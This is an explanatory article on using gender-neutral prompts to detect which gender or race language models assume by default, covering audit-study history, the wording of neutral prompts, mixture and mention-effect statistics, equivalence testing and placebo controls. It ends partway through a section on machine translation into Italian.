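# Gender-neutral prompts as a test of whether language models assume a gender or race when none is stated

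## What is a gender-neutral prompt, and why do bias studies include one?

A gender-neutral prompt is a request about a person that doesn't indicate the person's gender, given to a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that answers written instructions with text). Researchers who study bias compare these prompts with ones that do indicate gender to see whether the model assumes a gender when none is stated. The same method works for race.

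Suppose a hospital manager gives a model this short biography and asks what salary to offer:

> Daniel Harris has run an emergency department for nine years. He trained in Ohio, and he coaches a youth swimming team.

A second prompt has the same question about Laura Harris, with "she" in place of "he". A third reads: "The applicant has run an emergency department for nine years, trained in Ohio, and coaches a youth swimming team." The prompts about Daniel and Laura are labelled versions because they contain cues, meaning anything that states or signals a gender (here, a first name and a pronoun). The prompt about "the applicant" is the neutral version. If the model proposes $310,000 for Daniel and $295,000 for Laura, the gap is the $15,000 difference.

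### The matched pair

The Daniel and Laura prompts form a matched pair, which means they differ only in the gender or race they signal. Economists used matched pairs before language models existed, to study whether employers treat Black and White applicants differently. They could not answer this with ordinary labour statistics, because an employer sees far more of an applicant than a survey records, and any difference in outcomes might come from something the researcher never saw. Some researchers instead sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but two people never match in everything, and the actors knew the study's purpose. Written applications avoid both problems, and British researchers were using them by 1970.

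In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctively Black and White first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not identify as Black. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 15 for applicants with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference. The experiment measured how employers respond to a name, which might also suggest social class, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little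 sign that class explained the result.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes how audits of language models grew directly out of this work. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) followed the résumé method closely. They put common male and female names on 120 real résumés and asked several older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to judge them. Across all the models, women were about 14 per cent more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most of the models offered women lower pay.

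Every résumé in the 2004 experiment carried a name, since an employer would have found a nameless one odd. A language model will assess a nameless applicant as many times as the researcher likes, so it is practical to add a third version of the prompt that gives no name.

### What the third version adds

The gap between Daniel and Laura does not show how the model treats an applicant whose gender is not stated. It may treat that applicant much as it treats Daniel. A model's default is the gender or race it supplies, or behaves as if it had read, when a prompt states none, and only such a prompt can reveal it.

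A neutral prompt can also reveal a mention effect, in which stating any gender changes the answer. In *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2023) asked the model what makes a good professor, a good female professor and a good male professor. In English, only the two gendered answers mentioned equality and diversity. When the researchers asked for reasons to become a professor, the answers for both women and men included gender equality, and in German the model also mentioned a shortage of male professors. The neutral answers gave intellectual freedom, the joy of teaching and job security as reasons. Comparing only the male and female answers would have missed most of this, because the two were rather similar. Urchs and colleagues ran each of these prompts once, on a model now long out of date, so their example illustrates the effect without measuring it.

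Psychologists made a three-way comparison decades earlier, in 1970, when Broverman and colleagues studied how people picture a healthy man, a healthy woman and a healthy adult of no stated sex. *Gender stereotypes and mental health revisited*, a later repeat with 75 student nurses, most of them women, reports a different result. The three images were similar, and the generic adult had more in common with the healthy woman than with the healthy man. The sex people assume when none is stated may well depend on who is asked.

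### Ways of writing the neutral version

A researcher who wants to take the gender out of Daniel's biography has several options.

| Method | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| Delete names and pronouns | "Nine years running an emergency department. Trained in Ohio." |
| Use a role | "The applicant has run an emergency department for nine years." |
| Use singular "they" | "They have run an emergency department for nine years." |
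| Use a placeholder | "Candidate A has run an emergency department for nine years." |
| Use a unisex name | "Taylor Harris has run an emergency department for nine years." |
| Leave gender open in words | "The applicant, a person of any gender, has run an emergency department for nine years." |

Studies have used texts like these as if they were interchangeable. They are different treatments, and models can respond to the difference.

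In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for the same profession and asked which candidate suited the job better. With gendered first names on the CVs, the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. Rozado then replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", and the models chose A in 52.3 per cent of cases. This reflected a slight preference for the letter A rather than for men, because when Rozado alternated which gender got which letter, the models chose men and women about equally often.

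Singular "they" poses a different problem because it has two meanings. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that English speakers use it both for people who identify as neither male nor female and for people whose gender is unknown, and that models sometimes mistake it for a plural. Gerszberg and colleagues put "(they/them)" after unisex names and analysed those applicants as non-binary, a third labelled group, but another researcher could call almost the same prompt neutral. The models tended to rate these applicants as better qualified than the men or the women, although Gerszberg and colleagues suspected that the models might not have understood the pronouns.

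A unisex name avoids that ambiguity, but "Taylor Harris" may still suggest a race, an age or a class that "the applicant" does not. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) uses a gender-neutral name so that only the pronoun varies. It also cites earlier work by Levy and colleagues, who found that models decided differently for male, female and gender-neutral names. Even if a neutral name removed all indication of gender, its results might not fall between those for male and female names.

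The phrase "a person of any gender" mentions gender without specifying it, and that mention alone could affect a model's answer. One of Rozado's other experiments gives some reason to worry about this, because pronouns affected the models' choices even when they added almost no information about gender. When one of two candidates had "he/him" or "she/her" after a name that already signalled the same gender, the models chose that candidate 53.0 per cent of the time, and the advantage held for both men and women.

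The wording of a gender-neutral prompt can affect which gender a model depicts. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) prompted two image generators for photorealistic pictures using four everyday expressions, 400 times each, and used software to classify the faces. GPT Image 1.5 produced men in 99.2 per cent of the pictures for "a human being", 92.0 per cent for "an individual", 63.7 per cent for "a person" and 27.5 per cent for "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced mostly women for all four. These figures may not carry over to chatbots, but they make it hard to treat any one wording as the neutral prompt.

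Deleting explicit references to gender adds nothing to the text, but it leaves any residual cues, which are other details that hint at gender, such as a job or a hobby.

### An early example: neutral biographies from Wikipedia

Dhingra, Jayashanker and colleagues (2023), in *Queer People are People First*, built neutral texts on a larger scale. They took about 200 opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, each four to nine sentences long, and rewrote them with a method from *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021). The method replaces gendered pronouns with singular "they" and gendered nouns with neutral ones, then uses a language model to correct the grammar. For example, a boy's dream of being a fireman becomes "their dream is to be a firefighter". Dhingra and colleagues also replaced each person's name with a tag meaning "person", because a famous man's name would have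 revealed his gender.

The researchers added a sentence to each biography describing the subject as a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man or a lesbian woman, and left this sentence out of a control prompt. They then asked a version of GPT-3.5 to write two more lines and compared the wording of the continuations. The straight-man texts were most similar to the control, scoring 0.43 on a measure where higher means more alike, followed by straight woman at 0.39, gay man at 0.35 and lesbian woman at 0.33. A second measure, of how much social respect a text conveys, hardly differed between the control and the two straight labels but was clearly lower for the gay and lesbian ones.

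Dhingra and colleagues read this as evidence that the model treats heterosexuality as the norm. The result is much weaker evidence about gender, because the difference between 0.43 and 0.39 is small and every label names both a gender and a sexuality. They also acknowledge that their rewriting left some ungrammatical sentences and did not remove every implicit signal from the biographies. The method, which has outlasted the result, starts from real text, removes the obvious cues, adds each label back in a single sentence and keeps one copy without a label.

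### The person described and the person asking

In the salary example, two of the three prompts specify the applicant's gender, but none specifies the hospital manager's. A model's assumptions about a person in the text are separate from its assumptions about its user, so a study of one does not measure the other.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, distinguishes first-person fairness, which is fairness to the user, from third-person fairness, which is fairness to the people a system ranks or judges. In a hypothetical example, Lakisha asks a chatbot to help with a reference letter for Emily, and the answer matters to both women. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations, so the model could still receive Lakisha's name with a letter request that said nothing about Emily's gender.

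A prompt that is neutral about the user must leave out cues to the user's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) signalled identity through a line of stored memory giving a first name, a similar line giving a label such as "Black male", earlier conversations with users from a given group, and a rewriting of the request in African American Vernacular English. Users who don't state their identity may still signal it through the way they write.

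### Explicit and implicit bias

Social psychologists distinguish explicit bias, the attitudes a person consciously holds and can report, from implicit bias, the automatic associations a person makes between a group and some other idea. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) describe both definitions and the long dispute over what the usual test of implicit bias measures. On one view, it measures hidden personal prejudice. On another, which has gained ground, it measures which words and groups people have often encountered together.

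For language models, explicit and implicit bias differ mostly in how they are tested. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues (2024) found no bias in GPT-4 on three existing benchmarks, but did find it with indirect tasks. In one task, the model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must assign each word a name, such as Ben or Julia. The score is the share of career words given to the man's name, plus the share of family words given to the woman's name, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. Apsel and Jones ran fifteen such tests, on race, gender, religion and health, and found that scores depend on settings as well as on the model. When they switched on step-by-step reasoning, the average score for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181, while the average for Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

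Like these indirect tests, the neutral version avoids triggering caution that a model may have learned in training. A developer can train a model to be careful whenever a prompt names a woman or a Black applicant, but the neutral version names no group. Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that overcompensation from such training may explain why their models preferred to hire women.

Researchers use "implicit" and "explicit" to describe cues as well as bias, which is confusing because a study can easily use an explicit cue to look for implicit bias. Gerszberg and colleagues call a gendered name an implicit test and a pronoun in brackets an explicit one, while Tonneau and colleagues call names and dialect implicit and labels explicit. "Signalled" and "stated" are safer words for cues.

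### Markedness

The expectation that a model will have a particular default comes largely from linguistics. A linguistic form is marked when it carries something extra. The English plural is marked because it adds "-s" to the singular, which is unmarked. In 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh extended the idea to social groups. Masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender, and American texts usually mention a person's race only when the person is not White. Writers leave the dominant group unnamed because readers assume it. Urchs and colleagues encountered this in German, where the ordinary masculine word for "professor" produced such a generic answer that they had to add the word for "male" to get one about men.

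In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) applied the concept to text written by chatbots. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce 2,700 self-descriptions of imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." For each group, they looked for words that appeared significantly more often than in descriptions of the corresponding unmarked group. For Black women, a word had to be significantly more common than in both the White descriptions and the male ones. Descriptions of White personas mentioned fair skin and blue eyes. Descriptions of several other groups focused on culture and heritage, while those of non-binary people focused on gender itself and those of Black women on strength and resilience. Nearly all of these words are complimentary, so a search for hostile language would have missed them.

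Later work has found similar patterns. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), they appear less often when the prompt uses a name instead of the label. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) applies the same idea to automated feedback on identical essays, varying the student's stated attributes.

Cheng and colleagues chose "man" and "White" as the unmarked groups in advance, based on earlier research, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. All their prompts included a label, so they did not test how the models describe a person without one. The theory predicts that an unlabelled person should resemble the White man. The image generators Balestri tested matched this prediction on race, drawing people whom the software classed as white about 96 per cent of the time. They differed on gender, with GPT Image 1.5 drawing men in 70.6 per cent of its pictures and Gemini drawing women in 93.7 per cent.

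## What can be inferred from comparing male, female and neutral versions?

If a model gives "the applicant" almost the same answer as Daniel, it may have assumed the applicant was a man, but the averages from the three versions can't establish that.

### The mixture formula

Suppose the hospital manager asks the model for an hourly rate instead of a salary, and repeats each version of the question many times. The average rate is $100 (M) for Daniel, $94 (F) for Laura and $99 (N) for the applicant of unstated gender.

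The simplest explanation is that the model assumes a gender each time it reads the neutral version, then answers as if the prompt had stated that gender. If it assumes a man in a share p of cases and a woman in the rest, then

N = pM + (1 − p)F

With these numbers, 99 = 94 + 6p, so p = 5/6. On this reading, the model assumes a man five times out of six.

Rearranging the formula gives p = (N − F) / (M − F), so this method can measure a default only on questions where the model treats men and women differently. If M and F are equal, the denominator is zero and p cannot be estimated, because the model would give the same rate whether it pictured a man or a woman. A small gap between M and F makes the estimate imprecise. With a gap of $6 and a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of $1 in each average, the estimate of 5/6 has a standard error of about 0.22, and its 95 per cent interval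 runs from 0.4 to well past 1. With a gap of $2, the standard error would be about three times as large.

Sometimes N falls outside the range from M to F. If the applicant's average were $103, p would have to be 1.5, but a share can't exceed 1. Apart from chance error, no mixture of the male and female answers to that prompt could average $103, so something other than an assumed gender must have moved the answer. An average inside the range doesn't show that the model assumed a gender, because it could have arisen in many other ways.

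### The mention effect

The formula holds only if stating a gender changes nothing except which gender the model assumes. The professor prompts that Urchs and colleagues tried are a counterexample. Both gendered answers mentioned equality and diversity, but the neutral answer did not, so it cannot be a blend of the two.

Let d be the amount that stating any gender adds to the answer, whichever gender it is. Both labelled averages include d and the neutral average doesn't, so

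N = pM + (1 − p)F − d

With the same three averages, this becomes p = (5 + d) / 6.

| Mention effect (d) | Share assumed male (p) | What the model would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5/6 | Assuming a man five times out of six |
| −$2 | 1/2 | Assuming men and women equally often, and offering $2 less whenever a gender is stated |
| $1 | 1 | Always assuming a man, and offering $1 more whenever a gender is stated |

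All three rows fit the data exactly. Even p = 0 fits, if d is −$5. Statisticians call p and d non-identifiable here, which means that more data of the same kind can't separate them. Running each prompt a million times would make the three averages more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. The formula also simplifies the problem by assuming that d is the same for both genders. If a model's answers become more cautious when the prompt says "woman" than when it says "man", there are three unknowns instead of two.

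The effect of mentioning a gender is hard to measure directly because every edit to a prompt changes more than the gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment because it changes both the attribute and the wording. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time. They also tested two Llama models on neutral versions of 100 patient descriptions, made by removing every gender marker. On three yes-or-no questions about care, the effect of removing gender did not differ significantly from that of paraphrasing a similar share of the words.

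This doesn't show that the Llama models ignore gender. One hundred descriptions is a small sample, and paraphrasing a medical text can change its meaning, so the effect of removing gender has to be larger to stand out from the effect of paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues read such results as a failure to distinguish the two kinds of edit. But a researcher who measured only the effect of removing gender could easily have mistaken ordinary sensitivity to wording for a response to gender.

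Experimental psychologists have had similar trouble with neutral conditions. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and they are slower when the word and the ink disagree. A row of Xs can serve as the neutral version. Some theories of the task predict that neutral response times will fall halfway between the matching and mismatching ones, but Smith and Ulrich (2023), in *The neutral condition in conflict tasks*, found that neutral times tend to be nearer the matching ones. They also describe a related task in which people identify a letter surrounded by other letters. If the surrounding letters are removed to make a neutral version, people respond even faster than when all the letters match, because there is less to read. Deleting a name and pronouns from a biography could have a similar side effect.

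Adding neutral material also has side effects. In experiments where a cue shows people where to look, researchers have created a neutral condition by leaving out the cue or by showing cues everywhere at once. *Statistical learning in visual search reflects distractor rarity, not only attentional suppression* recounts the objections that people may be less alert without a cue and that a full set of cues makes the target easier to find than a single cue does. Researchers in that field still concluded that the neutral condition lies between the other two. An imperfect baseline can support a claim about the order of the conditions, but estimating p requires knowing exactly how far the neutral condition is from each of the others.

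### Averages that hide opposite defaults

Studies usually pool many prompts, which can hide defaults that differ by topic. Suppose a model offers men $100 and women $94 in both surgery and midwifery, and always assumes that surgeons are men and midwives are women. Its average offer on neutral prompts is $100 for surgeons and $94 for midwives. The pooled average is $97, which gives p = 1/2, so the model looks balanced even though it assumes a gender every time.

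Opposite skews from different wordings can cancel out in the same way. GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men for "a person" and mostly women for "someone". If Balestri had pooled only those two prompts, the result would have been 45.6 per cent men, which is close to an even split even though neither prompt produced one.

Pooling can also produce a false alarm. Suppose surgeons get $100 if male and $94 if female, while midwives get $96 if male and $100 if female. If the model again assumes male surgeons and female midwives, both neutral averages are $100. The pooled figures are M = $98, F = $97 and N = $100, so N lies outside the range even though there is no mention effect and each topic is a pure mixture. The range test is therefore reliable only for one prompt at a time, and it is better to estimate p separately for each topic before averaging.

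### Two assumptions or one answer?

The mixture formula also assumes that the model settles on a gender. The model may instead propose a rate suited to someone whose gender is unknown, as a sensible recruiter would. If it proposes about $97 every time, its average matches that of a model that assumes a man half the time and a woman the other half.

Repeated sampling can sometimes distinguish a model that switches between assumptions from one that has a single answer for everybody. The first should produce some answers near $100 and others near $94, while the second should produce one cluster near $97. How well this works depends on how much the answers vary. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, explain that an equal mix of two bell curves with the same spread has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The combined heights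 of men and women, which statistics textbooks often used as an example of a two-peaked distribution, have only one peak in survey data on Americans in their twenties, because the two averages are just 5.2 inches apart and each standard deviation is nearly 3 inches.

For the same reason, a $6 gap produces two peaks in an equal mix only if the answers to each labelled prompt have a standard deviation below $3. An uneven mix needs more separation. If the model assumes a man five times as often as a woman, the centres must be about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation must be below about $1.94.

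Clusters can also appear without any switching between genders. Schilling and his co-authors reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, which shows two peaks although all the students were men. In another class, the men's self-reported heights clustered at exactly six feet, probably because shorter men had rounded up. Language models may also favour round figures, so clusters at $95 and $100 could have nothing to do with gender. The labelled versions can help check this. If the answers to the Daniel version cluster at both figures, the same pattern in the neutral answers is not evidence of switching.

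A single peak doesn't rule out switching either, but switching increases the spread of answers. If each labelled version has standard deviation s, a mixture has variance s² + p(1 − p)(M − F)². With s = $4, a $6 gap between M and F, and an equal mix, the variance is 16 + 9 = 25, so the standard deviation rises from $4 to $5. Two hundred answers per version would usually be enough to detect this increase. A vaguer prompt might produce more varied answers even without switching, so it is better to compare the full distribution of neutral answers with a blend of Daniel's and Laura's.

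When the clusters are clearly separate, we can work out both d and p, which we could not do from the averages alone. Suppose the neutral answers gather at $99 and $93, each exactly $1 below a labelled average. Then d is $1, if it is the same for both genders, and the relative sizes of the clusters give p.

When answers are yes or no, repeating a question cannot distinguish a model that assumes a gender each time from one that applies a single policy to applicants of unknown gender. If a model shortlists 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, assuming each gender half the time gives a shortlisting rate of 50 per cent, but a single policy could give the same rate. Repeated sampling is also of little use at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word. A model that leans only slightly towards assuming a man could then appear to do so every time. Bellibatlu, Singh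 and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, found that three of the four models they ran on local machines never varied across five repeats at this setting.

### Does the neutral answer match the male one?

Some studies count matching answers instead of comparing averages. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so if its neutral and male answers match in 91 per cent of cases, that may be weaker evidence of a male default than it sounds. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a clinical AI system sixteen invented patients and ran each case ten times without changing anything. Two runs of the same case disagreed on a yes-or-no decision 8.7 per cent of the time. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2 per cent) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9 per cent). Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

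Self-disagreement also makes match counts insensitive to real differences. Let a be the chance of a "yes" to the male version and b the chance of a "yes" to the neutral one. The two answers differ with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and gives the first with probability a on one version of a prompt and b on the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the mismatch rate between the versions equals the average of their self-disagreement rates, 2a(1 − a) and 2b(1 − b), plus (a − b)². If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, the self-disagreement rates are 50 and 48 per cent, averaging 49. The ten-point difference between a and b raises the mismatch rate by only one point, to 50 per cent, so a study that counted mismatches would almost certainly miss it.

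Recording the direction of each mismatch is more informative. If mismatches arise only by chance, the male version should get the "yes" about as often as the neutral one. As explained above, pooling can still hide effects that run in opposite directions on different cases. The model's internal probabilities, where available, are more sensitive still. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping a biography to female lowered the odds of "professor" by roughly 40 per cent on average, but the gender swaps changed the model's final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

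### "Not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

A non-significant difference between the neutral and male answers means only that the data don't provide strong evidence that they differ. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this can happen because there is no meaningful difference or because the study was too small or noisy to find one. This weakens a common argument for a male default, which is that the neutral answers differ significantly from the female ones but not from the male ones.

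The argument can fail badly even when the model is balanced. Suppose the true averages are $100, $97 and $94, with the neutral version in the middle, there is no mention effect, and individual answers have a standard deviation of $5. If a researcher collects only 20 answers to each version, each $3 difference from the neutral version has a little under an even chance of reaching significance. About a third of such studies would find that the neutral version differed significantly from the female one but not from the male one, and about a third would find the reverse, so about two-thirds would report a default that doesn't exist.

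To argue that two versions are equal, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, and Tomek and colleagues both recommend two one-sided tests. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say $2 in either direction, ideally before seeing the data. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out a difference above +$2 and, separately, whether they rule out a difference below −$2. If the data rule out both, the two versions count as equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −$2 and +$2.

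In the original example, Daniel's average is $1 above the neutral one. With 20 answers per version and a standard deviation of $5, the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −$1.70 to $3.70. The result is inconclusive because it shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence. With 200 answers per version and the same averages and standard deviation, the interval runs from $0.20 to $1.80. The difference is now significant, but the versions also count as equivalent because the whole interval falls within the $2 margin the researcher chose.

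There is no universal rule for choosing the bounds, but the mixture formula shows what a choice implies. If there is no mention effect, a neutral average within $2 of the male one means that p is at least 2/3, so the model could still be assuming a woman up to a third of the time. Bounds of $1 would raise the minimum to 5/6 but require more data. An equivalence test compares only the answers, so passing it doesn't rule out a mention effect. If d were −$3, a model that assumes men and women equally often would pass, because N would equal M.

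### The shared baseline

Many researchers subtract the same neutral average from the results for prompts that specify a man and from the results for prompts that specify a woman. Across many topics, the two differences will tend to rise and fall together even if gender has no effect.

To see why, suppose the three true averages are equal and each measured average has an independent chance error with variance v. The two differences are M − N and F − N. Each contains two errors, so each has variance 2v. The only error they share is the one in N, so their covariance is v. The correlation is therefore

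v / 2v = 0.5

If the neutral average happens to be low on one topic, both labelled versions will seem to raise the answer, and if it happens to be high on another, both will seem to lower the answer. On a graph, this looks just like a mention effect whose size varies by topic.

Clinical trials have the same problem when they compare several treatments with one control group. In *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control*, Kudenchuk and Hallstrom (2008) give the correlation as 1 / (1 + k), where k is the size of the control group divided by the size of each treatment group. Simulations in *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* matched this formula, including a correlation of 0.33 when the control group was twice as large as each treatment group.

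Kudenchuk and Hallstrom used this to explain a puzzling result. A heart failure trial had compared an implanted defibrillator and a drug, amiodarone, with the same placebo group. Overall, the defibrillator reduced deaths by 23 per cent and the drug had no significant effect. Yet the two treatments seemed to do well and badly in the same subgroups of patients. The correlation was 0.92, compared with about 0.55 expected from the shared placebo group alone. In patients with more severe heart failure, the defibrillator appeared not to work, contrary to most other trials. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom argue that the placebo patients in that subgroup had probably done unusually well by chance. They worked from published figures and could not check this patient by patient.

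Language models are much easier to resample than patients. Running the neutral prompt four times as often as each labelled one lowers the spurious correlation between the male-neutral and female-neutral differences to 0.2. A better option is to collect two separate batches of neutral answers and compare one with the male version and the other with the female version. The two differences then share no chance error, so any remaining correlation needs another explanation.

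### Adding a placebo detail and a planted difference

The most useful addition to the three versions is a second neutral prompt with a placebo, an irrelevant detail such as "The applicant lives at number 12." If adding the house number changes the average, the model is responding to the presence of an extra detail. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) used house numbers and favourite colours as placebos.

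In the worked example, suppose the house number raises the neutral average from $99 to $100. The labelled prompts also contain an extra detail, so $100 is the fairer figure to compare with them, and p becomes 1 instead of 5/6. If the house number instead lowers the average to $97, p becomes 1/2. These two cases are the second and third rows of the table, and the placebo result is evidence about which one applies.

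The placebo should change about as much text as the gender label does, because larger edits affect answers more. On one of the questions Yang and colleagues asked, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent as they paraphrased more of the prompt. It is also better to use several placebos, because any single detail might matter for some unforeseen reason. *ACE-Align* (2026), which studies how models answer as people from different cultures, used two placebos, changing the respondent's ID letter and changing an initial. Both changed the answers much less than changing the respondent's education did, which is good evidence that the model was responding to education in particular.

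An edit's effect needs to be compared with that of a placebo, such as a paraphrase, and not only with the variation between repeats of an unchanged prompt. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and Llama model, and in 14 of them the edit's effect exceeded the model's random variation. In only two of those 14 did it also exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

A placebo such as a house number can't remove the whole mention effect, d. It accounts for the part that comes from adding any detail, but not for any part that comes from raising the subject of gender. A phrase such as "a person of any gender" might help to estimate the second part, although a model could treat it as a sign that the employer cares about equality. Unless the second part is known to be small, the placebo narrows the range of plausible values for p but doesn't determine a single value.

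The other addition is a planted difference, which shows whether the study could have found an effect had one existed. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of how models judge résumés, notes that studies of bias rarely check this. It did so by confirming that the models detected real differences in candidates' quality. Yang and colleagues asked their two models "Is this patient male?" before and after swapping the patient's gender, and the answer changed 87 per cent of the time for one model and 96 per cent for the other. Such a check would expose a test that never detects anything, but it provides little evidence about whether the test could detect a $1 difference in pay.

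Testing whether a study can measure a default needs a planted difference of known size, close to the size in dispute, as in the hiring, lending and triage audit in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). A researcher can plant a default by drawing three quarters of a set of answers from Daniel's prompt and one quarter from Laura's, then analysing them as if they came from the neutral prompt. The analysis should return p = 0.75. If estimates from repeated draws range from 0.3 to 1.2, the study is too small to measure the model's real default. This checks only the statistics, because all the answers come from labelled prompts, so the placebo is still needed to deal with the mention effect.

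## What gender and race do models supply when they write about an unspecified person?

A more direct way to find a default is to have a model write about someone and see which gender or race appears in the text. If a story about "the applicant" later uses "he", the model has supplied a gender, and researchers don't have to infer it from average pay offers. The result depends heavily on the task. A model can write an English story without pronouns, but it usually has to choose a gender at the first noun when translating into Italian, and it has to show a face in a portrait. The result also depends on the subject of the text, and the default is not always male or White.

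### Stories about talking animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested what gender models give animal characters. They gave six models an unfinished line in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives, and asked for up to three sentences. By varying the animal, the destination and the sampling temperature, they collected 23,800 stories. Software then picked out the pronouns that referred to the animal rather than to another character. On 200 stories that the researchers labelled by hand, the software scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

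They chose animals partly because they expected developers to have trained models to be careful about the gender of doctors and flight attendants, but not of bears. Human authors may also treat animals differently. Walsh told Seattle's Child, a parenting magazine, that writers who think hard about a human character's gender tend to be less careful about an animal's.

The models wrote about male animals in 40.6 per cent of the stories and female animals in 2.2 per cent. In the rest they called the animal "it" or repeated its name, and only two stories used "they" for a single animal. Bears were female in 8 stories out of 3,400, and more than half of all the female characters were cats. The animals' gender varied little with temperature or destination but a great deal between models. The last column below gives the female share of the stories in which the animal had a gender.

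| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share where gendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

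GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-4o but wrote male animals far more often, so the skew has not simply faded as models have improved. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

The human figures come from a survey by The Pudding (2025), a data journalism site, in which 1,327 people finished almost the same line. They made the animal male about three times as often as female. Popular children's books also have more male animals. In the 300 that Walsh had examined, more than 90 per cent of the frogs and wolves were male, while cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female (University of Washington, 2026).

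Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. That figure uses the models' stories about all four destinations, but the survey of people asked only about a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8 per cent of the animals were female, a nearly fivefold difference. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did in those stories, 31.6 per cent against 39.8. The survey's respondents were volunteers from The Pudding's readership, and a cover story hid its purpose from them, so a small difference would mean little, but a nearly fivefold one is harder to dismiss.

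The ungendered stories are more ambiguous, because "it" is also the ordinary English pronoun for an animal. GPT-5.1 used "it" for 99.3 per cent of birds, but made dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice male in more than 77 per cent of stories. If the model generally avoided gender, it would presumably have done so for dogs as well.

The gender balance in stories about people can be quite different from that in stories about animals. In 2023, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues asked five models for very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships, without stating anyone's gender or race (*Laissez-Faire Harms*, 2024). Women appeared slightly more often than their share of the population, by a factor of 1.07, and were most overrepresented among students. Characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5 per cent in nearly every case. Those models, which include ChatGPT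 3.5 and Llama 2, are now outdated. Finkley and colleagues did not ask their models for stories about people, so the 95 per cent male share among gendered animals cannot be generalised to all characters.

### Translation into a language that requires a gender

Translators from English into Italian often have to choose a gender, because "the developer" must become either *lo sviluppatore* or *la sviluppatrice*. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, used this to measure which gender models choose by default. They took a standard set of sentences about people in various jobs and replaced each "he" or "she" with "they". In one sentence, for example, a developer visits the hairdresser because "they needed to cut their hair". Three models translated the edited sentences, and software identified the gender of each translated job title.

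Llama 2 used the masculine in 85.3 per cent of the sentences where the software could detect a gender. TowerBase, which is Llama 2 with further training on translation material, used it in 85.6 per cent. TowerInstruct, which is TowerBase with further training to follow translation instructions, used it in 75.2 per cent. The three models have the same size and design, so the drop very probably comes from the instruction training, though Manna and colleagues can't say which part of it. The test is recent, but the models are small and old, with Llama 2 dating from 2023.

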